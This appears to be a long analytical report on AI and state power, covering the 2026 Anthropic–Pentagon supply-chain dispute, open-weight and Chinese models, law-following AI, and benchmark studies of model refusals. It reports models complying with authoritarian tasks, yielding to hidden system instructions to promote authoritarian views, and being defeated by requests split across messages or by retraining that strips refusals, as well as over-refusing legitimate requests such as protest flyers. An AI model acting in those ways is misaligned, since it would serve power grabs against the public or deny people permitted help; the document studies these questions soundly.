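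Counterbalancing could reduce the risk. The armed police and the army could use systems from different makers, and every update could require approval from people in separate organisations. This would conflict with preparing for war, because forces that fight together need shared networks. The Party already accepts a similar trade-off with its commissars. Larry Wortzel, an expert on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that giving commissars the same authority as commanders may slow AI-assisted decisions. Requiring the chairman's live authorisation would let an enemy paralyse the force by cutting the connection. But if the machines could act alone when cut off, a plotter might exploit that.

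A partly automated army would probably suit a Chinese leader best. Drones under central control could make it harder for a general to seize Beijing, and human units could still resist if engineers betrayed the leader. As machines replaced more of those units, his generals would threaten him less and the engineers more, and he would have fewer soldiers to defend him against either.

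## AI suppliers as a limit on the state

The US government buys the most capable AI models from a few private companies, which can attach conditions to the sale. A president who wanted to automate surveillance or force would need at least one of those companies to cooperate. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government responded by declaring the company a risk to national security.

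### From contract to blacklist

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms were looser for defence customers than for commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

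Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. Once it has delivered a model for the Pentagon's systems, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept what is now called an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

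Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It objected to mass surveillance partly because it thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that legislators had never considered when they wrote the law.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

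On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. 4713, was enacted in 2018 and covers information technology more broadly. Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic, had written the memo supporting the section 3252 designation on 2 March. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

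### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin heard the other claims in California. She blocked the government's actions later in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim.

The law in the case is aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin held that this covers secret attacks, not a company that openly insists on a contract term. The law also requires Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, and Lin found no sign that he had. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who holds a different post, had supplied it.

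The government also changed its explanation. In mid-March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and the government eventually argued that the company might poison a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and that many software suppliers could try the same thing.

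Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had no authority to order agencies to stop using its products. She also accepted that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier it chooses.

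Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act does not require the threat to come from an adversary, and its list of threats ends with the words "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to include operating or controlling a product, whatever the motive. Anthropic fell under this definition because it builds restrictions into Claude, which Katsas wrote had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026) quotes the opinions at length.

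The facts in Lin's order suggest that these incidents were minor. In one, the Centers for Disease Control had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designations that the company had no objection. Katsas would reply that the act concerns risk, so officials need not wait until a model fails in battle.

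The judges also disagreed about motive. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. The company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Hegseth acted only when the negotiations failed. This reasoning explains the exclusion well, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term. It does little to explain why he also tried to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all, an order the appeals court was not reviewing.

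Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "otherwise manipulate" in context to mean deliberate subversion through deception. At the hearing in May she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She found that the act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not decide the First Amendment question.

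Henderson's reading fits the text better. If any control over a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no reason to mention sabotage or malice. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology industry association, objects that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Nearly all software has built-in limits, so a defense secretary could use the majority's reading against many other suppliers. Under that reading, a company can also be excluded just for building refusals into its model.

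Both rulings can stand for now because they interpret different laws. The designation that survived keeps defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts, as MeriTalk explained when the appeals court first declined to suspend it in April. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases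 are a small basis for a prediction.

### Who decides what is lawful

The Pentagon's best argument is that people accountable to voters should decide how the military uses AI. Voters choose the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and Congress can change the law, but Amodei is not elected. A missile maker does not decide where the military may fire its missiles. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military cannot base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

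This argument is strongest in an emergency. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to phone the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. If his account is right, an officer facing an incoming attack might have had to wait for an executive in San Francisco to approve one. Katsas similarly worried that restricted models could stop unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

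The best argument on the other side is that the executive's own lawyers often decide what counts as "lawful". In 2002 Justice Department lawyers secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard a prisoner. They relied on a definition of torture so narrow that the department withdrew it in 2004, after it leaked. A supplier bound by an "any lawful use" clause would have had little basis to object before then. Judges may never review secret programmes, and Hegseth has already replaced senior military lawyers who he thought might obstruct the president.

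The law also places few limits on the two uses in dispute. Agencies already buy Americans' location data without a warrant, and no court has clearly forbidden this. The Pentagon wrote most of the rules on autonomous weapons itself, so it can rewrite or waive them. An "any lawful use" clause therefore restrains the government least in the areas Anthropic was worried about.

The Pentagon is right that elected officials should decide, but they include members of Congress, who could write both prohibitions into law. A law would be better than a contract because it would bind every supplier as well as the government. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal is a reasonable stopgap, provided the government can buy elsewhere. The Society for the Rule of Law describes a brief that similarly argues that Anthropic may configure its products as it likes and the Pentagon may decline them.

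The government's penalties went well beyond refusing to buy a product. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that no defense secretary had ever used this power against an American company, Newsday reported. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, while the Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. A smaller supplier might not survive such penalties, and other companies can now estimate what a refusal would cost them.

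### What rival suppliers accepted

Other AI companies agreed to the Pentagon's standard, according to Axios. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors and that none of them had raised such concerns.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's two concerns, but the contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its policy. After criticism, OpenAI added a sentence barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud with its own safeguards, which could restrain the Pentagon more than a contract term alone. Amodei, who had an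 obvious interest in criticizing a rival, dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo that Lin's order quotes.

A supplier's refusal limits the government only if competing suppliers refuse too, whereas one official's refusal can hold up an order that has to pass through a chain of officials. Suppose five companies could each do a job, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of accepting it. The chance that at least one accepts is about 83 percent (1 − 0.7^5).

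Google's experience with Project Maven fits this pattern. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against the company's work for the programme, and Google did not renew the contract. The Pentagon continued with other suppliers, and Maven grew. Companies have also loosened their own restrictions. OpenAI removed its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later.

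Employees may resist the state's demands for longer than their employers do. Staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion. The best engineers are hard to replace, so a company might refuse some work to keep them.

Anthropic's refusal made public a disagreement that would otherwise have stayed in contract negotiations, much as the resignations over Nixon's order did in 1973. The government still wanted the company's products. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, which the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using. A supplier with a much better model than its competitors has some protection against punishment. But there is no public evidence that the refusal stopped the Pentagon from carrying out any particular surveillance programme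 or weapons project.

### Open-weight models

Suppliers lose most of their leverage once a government can run a model without them. Meta had no say in the Department of Government Efficiency's use of Llama 2, for example. A licence may forbid some uses, but a user who has the model's files can ignore it. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on a Llama model, although Meta's terms banned military use. Meta called the use unauthorised and could do little else. Days later the company announced that US defence agencies could use its models.

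Anthropic is in a similar position with models it has already delivered. The Pentagon can keep running them, and Anthropic would not know if officers used one for mass surveillance. But Anthropic can still withhold the next model, which matters while models improve quickly, since a two-year-old system may be much worse than a new one.

An agency that wants to do something a supplier forbids has to decide how good a model it needs. An open-weight model would probably be good enough to sort millions of messages by political opinion, but planning a complex cyber operation might require the best model available. Open-weight models have generally trailed the leading closed ones by some months, so a supplier's refusal may only delay a use of AI. US agencies' options are limited because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and security officials distrust them. But American companies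 publish some too, including two that OpenAI released in August 2025 under a licence that permits almost any use.

### Suppliers in China

Chinese companies have a legal duty to help the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to hand over data that those agencies need for national security or criminal investigations. By law, officials must follow proper procedures, but a company that thought they had not would have to complain to courts that the Party supervises.

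The Party also works inside companies. Its charter requires a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires firms to support that organisation's activities. In most private firms, the organisation gives the Party information and a way to apply pressure but does not run the business. The state sometimes takes a more direct role. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors.

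Companies in China need the government's approval to sell many AI products. Since August 2023 they have had to register generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion. The internet regulator had registered 302 of these services by the end of 2024. To meet a technical standard used in this process, a model must refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it is supposed to refuse, many of which are political. The Chinese government thus tells companies what their models may not do, whereas Anthropic tried to set such limits for the US government. The registration rules do not cover systems that companies never offer to the public, such as a tool built only for the police or the army.

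Chinese firms have occasionally resisted the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to give customers' loan data to a credit agency backed by the central bank. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the finance company he controlled, and by late 2021 Ant was sharing consumer credit data with the central bank. Didi went ahead with a New York listing in 2021 despite regulators' concerns. Within days regulators removed its apps from Chinese app stores, and a year later they fined it under China's data laws.

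These companies were defending their data, profits or plans to raise money. There is no public record of a Chinese AI company refusing to let the police or the army use its models. Firms may stall in private, but there is more evidence of resistance from the officials who switched off the "Zero Trust" system than from any AI company. Refusal would also achieve less in China, because DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish their models' files, which a security agency can download.

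### A company with a veto

A supplier that could reliably stop a government would hold a great deal of power. In 2022 Elon Musk received an emergency request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He refused because he feared escalation. Whether or not he was right, a businessman who was not accountable to Ukrainian voters had made a military decision for their country during a war.

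An AI company could have far more influence if ministries, police forces and armies all relied on its models. It might refuse work for one party's government and accept the same work from the next, or threaten to withdraw its models to avoid regulation. Forethought warns of a more extreme version of this danger, in which company heads plant secret loyalties in their models.

The danger depends partly on how a company refuses. A company that publishes a few limits in advance and applies them to every government acts somewhat like a legislature, and customers who dislike the limits can go elsewhere. It acts more like a commander if it approves operations one at a time. Anthropic's two prohibitions were mostly limits of the first kind, but the phone call that Michael described would have been case-by-case approval.

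Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, so its limits depended on officials keeping their word. The ability to switch the model off remotely would have made the limits much stronger, but it would also have made the Pentagon's fear of sabotage reasonable. Governments and suppliers could avoid this trade-off by having a third party check compliance. Congress could set the limits and give an auditor with security clearance access to the usage records, so that neither the president nor the company would be the only judge of whether the military had kept to them.

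## Whether AI models would refuse

A model trained to refuse could restrain officials even on networks that its maker can't see, which a contract can't do. Some legal scholars and AI companies therefore want AI agents to be able to refuse orders, as officials and soldiers can, so that a leader who automated the state would still face some resistance from inside it.

### Law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of this idea in *Law-Following AI*. They want AI agents in government to be loyal to the people they work for but to refuse illegal actions, even on a direct order. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its boss and the risk of getting caught is low enough. A henchman can look law-abiding for a long time, just as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police.

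O'Keefe and colleagues care most that AI agents obey constitutional law, the core of criminal law and the basic rules on compensating people for harm. The agents would not have to obey every law perfectly. Models can now read laws and rulings directly, so programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, as older proposals assumed they would. In spring 2025 an OpenAI model earned several A+ grades on law school exams, according to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

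The main argument for the proposal is that the threat of punishment, which helps keep human officials within the law, does not work on software. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who needs daily medicine to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, which the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he could not sue it, because the civil rights statute covers only persons. The staff who withheld the medicine believed the note, so if the state was immune from such lawsuits, as some are, he would have nobody to sue.

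O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want AI agents to be checked before they can do harm. An agency would have to show that an agent follows the law before giving it a sensitive job, much as the FBI turns away applicants with serious convictions. Courts could cancel regulations written by agents that don't follow the law. Congress could also require agencies to use chips that won't run uncertified agents.

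Nobody can yet guarantee how a trained model will behave. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that current training methods often fail, even in the leading models. Hernandez Delgado (2025) also questions in *The Law-Following AI Framework* whether these methods can make models keep following the law over time. A certificate of legal compliance would therefore mean little unless someone tested the model again after each update.

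### Law or the developer's values

Even an AI agent that always followed the law would do little against executive aggrandizement, because the leaders Bermeo describes mostly acted legally. It would have helped carry out the 2014 Turkish law that gave the justice minister power over judges' careers, since parliament had passed it.

Some developers' published rules go further than the law. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic says its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. Anthropic's rules are in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Like Forethought, Anthropic argues from the premise that a usurper needs other people's cooperation. It asks Claude to refuse as one of those people might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge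 legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the action is open or secret.

A rule like this could cover the Turkish law, but it lets a private company define the legitimate use of public power, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to rely on law. They cite the controversy over Google's Gemini in early 2024, when its image generator drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics accused Google of training its politics into the model. Elected representatives write the law and courts settle disputes about what it means, but neither has that role for a company's values.

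For ordinary government work, the law is a better standard for what a model should refuse than a developer's own rules. A developer's rule that goes beyond the law is easier to defend if it is short, public and limited to extreme cases, such as helping a leader rule without elections after a captured legislature has made that legal.

### What models do when someone asks

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested whether models follow such rules. In March 2026, it gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, at six levels of difficulty. AI judges scored each answer out of five, and a score of four or more counted as resistance.

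Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only Chinese model, complied with nearly 80 percent. When Hall spread a request over several messages, DeepSeek complied every time, while Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted.

These differences almost disappeared when Hall asked for routine changes to software that openly served an authoritarian purpose. All five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database, and Claude added logging to a program that gave worse answers to a company's critics. Claude refused to improve code for identifying political dissidents, but Hall describes such refusals as very rare. He had not yet compared the AI judges' scores with human ones, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested.

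*PowerBench*, published in October 2026, measures whether models become more cautious when more power is at stake. Martorell and colleagues tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. On average, the models refused 3.1 percent of requests if the user would gain power without anyone losing it, 14.5 percent if someone else would lose power and the user would gain none, and 23.6 percent if the user would take power from someone else. In this last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 percent when the power would be taken from an individual to 41.3 percent when it would be taken from a whole society.

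None of the requests in *PowerBench* mentioned an illegal or harmful method, so a law-following agent had no clear reason to refuse them. *PowerBench* therefore measures caution about power more than respect for the law. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1 to 35 percent across models. Martorell and colleagues found no clear difference in overall refusal between models from US and Chinese developers. This does not contradict Hall's result for DeepSeek, because he tested only one Chinese model and his requests were openly repressive.

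Martorell and colleagues also varied the nationalities of the user and the person or group losing power. Models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. For China, they found no overall bias. The effects were small. Swapping the American and Chinese sides changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points, and American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction. All of these requests involved two countries, so they are weak evidence about whether models would help a president take power from his own Congress.

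The odds that a model would refuse a request to shift power roughly doubled if the user claimed to be an AI agent. In an automated ministry, agents might get most of their instructions from other agents, so this added caution could slow down an unlawful plan. But it would also slow down lawful work, and an agent could avoid it by claiming to be human.

### Who writes the instructions

A model's attitudes also depend on the operator, who sets it up for a particular job and writes its standing instructions. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from the United States, China, Europe and Russia for authoritarian leanings. It used psychological questionnaires, scenarios in which the model had to choose an action, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political issues.

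A model's country of origin did not predict its results. When the models answered the questionnaires in their own words, DeepSeek V3.2 gave authoritarian answers 17 percent of the time and Alibaba's Qwen3 40 percent. Among American models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave them 21 percent of the time, GPT-5 Mini 23 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 52 percent. The margins of error are wide, and the questionnaires were written for people. On the realistic tasks, the highest rate was about 8 percent.

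Einwiller and colleagues then added a short standing instruction to secretly promote authoritarian views. It made 15 of the 17 models more authoritarian, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Russia's YandexGPT 5 resisted. How models respond to such instructions matters more for a seizure of power than their default opinions, because the people who run a government system write its instructions.

### What these tests miss

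Most of these tests use a single conversation in which the request reveals its purpose. An AI agent working in a government agency would more often get a small task, such as cleaning up a list or fixing a program, and might never learn what it was for. Hall's software requests are the most similar to such tasks, and the models did worst on them even though the purpose was visible in the code.

A leader could also divide a large plan into parts that are harmless on their own, but each extra task gives an agent another chance to notice something. If a plan had 200 tasks and each had an independent 1 percent chance of making an agent suspicious, the chance that at least one would do so is about 87 percent (1 − 0.99^200). The real chance would be lower, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things. A refusal would also stop only one task unless someone who could investigate the rest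 learned of it. An outside auditor who can see the whole workflow would be more useful than an agent that tries to guess the purpose of each task.

The public version of a model may also differ from the one a government uses. Hall points out that his results can't show what someone with special access inside a government or an AI company could get a model to do. Anthropic's constitution, as published in January, covers its general-access models but not every specialised one. An agency could also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

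The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic also gives American suppliers a commercial reason to build models that refuse less. Congress could reverse that incentive by requiring government AI systems to follow the law. Some officials would object that testing slows AI adoption. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal, and they have not yet worked out how to answer it.

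### Refusing to help the people who resist

Models can also fail by refusing too much. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used AI to help write 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting around a rule. In most of them, the rule did not deserve to be obeyed, for example because the authority behind it was illegitimate, the rule was unjust, or officials had applied it unfairly. One user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

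Across 18 versions of models from seven families, the models refused 75.4 percent of these requests, counting answers that offered sympathy or other options but not the help the user wanted. Even among requests that didn't need information that could be dangerous in other hands, they refused 59.6 percent. They helped slightly more often, in 32.9 percent of cases, when the authority was illegitimate, the category closest to an unlawful government.

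The models often recognised the problem with a rule and still refused to help evade it. More than half of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. Grok 4 helped most often, in 58 percent of cases, but it also helped with a third of requests to evade good rules. No version of GPT-5.4 helped in more than 11 percent of cases. Pattison and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were best at telling flawed rules from good ones, but no model did it well.

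This caution is defensible because a model has only the user's account, and anyone can describe a rule as unjust. The test also left out requests for help with a complaint or a lawsuit, so it does not show that models would refuse to help people challenge a government through the courts. But if the courts have stopped working, people may have to break rules to resist.

A model that only avoids rule-breaking will tend to favour whoever writes the rules, because a government can usually describe its requests as enforcement, while its opponents may have to ask for help with evasion. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found a related imbalance. In March 2026 the board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about online content, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about ten governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five places,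 including China, that punish criticism of the authorities, and 14 percent of requests about five freer ones.

Chinese and American models both showed this pattern. DeepSeek's V3 refused 35 percent of requests about the restrictive places and 7 percent about the freer ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 and 16 percent. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none. The requests came from Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply. The Oversight Board could not tell whether training data, deliberate restrictions or something else caused the difference.

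### Who decides what is lawful

A law-following AI agent needs a way to decide what the law requires when the president and the courts disagree. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. If every agency used the same model, one strange interpretation could disrupt the whole government.

An agent could instead predict how a court would rule. It would have to disregard illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. But many of the rules that bind the executive never come before a judge, so the agent would often have few rulings to go on. Secret surveillance, where refusal might matter most, is one such area.

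A simpler rule would have AI agents defer to the president's lawyers. The president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves that job to the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a statute requiring AI agents to reject some of those interpretations would violate the Constitution. But an agent that always deferred to the department would have accepted its 2002 advice allowing waterboarding until the department withdrew it. Such an agent would rarely obstruct a president who chose lawyers willing to approve his plans.

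A sensible compromise would be for the agent to obey any court order that binds its agency, and otherwise to follow the executive's reading of the law unless that reading is plainly wrong. Like a soldier's duty to disobey plainly illegal orders, this rule is weak against a president who gives only arguably legal ones. Three Supreme Court justices would have upheld the emergency tariffs, so an AI customs agent that refused to collect them in 2025 would have been guessing how the Court would rule. In doubtful cases, the agent could stop and pass the task to a named official, if the agency still employed people who could do the work.

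O'Keefe and colleagues also cite a suggestion that military AI could stay out of a truly ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human troops. That might be safer than picking a side, but it would favor a leader who already had the loyal tenth of the force that Davidson describes.

Tying agents to the courts would also give judges much more power. One trial judge's unusual opinion might immediately change how every agent in the government behaved. To reduce this danger, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges from around the country hear such disputes first. Conversely, under the limits on injunctions since *Trump v. CASA*, an agent that looked only at court orders could stop applying an illegal policy to the people who sued but keep applying it to everyone else.

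### Where the Party controls the law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic the law, though imperfect, is more legitimate than any other single source of values. Their argument depends on democracy, so it does not work for China, where the Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

A law-following AI agent in the Chinese police would help track down protesters, because Chinese law allows it. It would be more likely to refuse local officials who broke national rules, like those in Zhengzhou who turned bank customers' health codes red. These refusals would protect some citizens from local abuse, but they would also make local officials easier for Beijing to control, which would probably strengthen the central leadership.

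An agent could instead follow the Party's own rules on collective decisions, and might object if a general secretary decided a major matter alone. But he could have the rules changed, and in the army the Chairman Responsibility System already gives him the final say. At most, the agent could warn his colleagues by forcing him to change the rules openly, as Xi Jinping did when he had the presidential term limit removed in 2018.

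AI agents could also follow international human rights law, which the Oversight Board applies to companies. An agent that did so would refuse to help punish peaceful criticism, even where national law required it. A foreign developer could train a model this way, but the Party would have no reason to use it. Chinese developers must already build refusals into their public services in order to register them, and these refusals mostly protect the Party from its critics.
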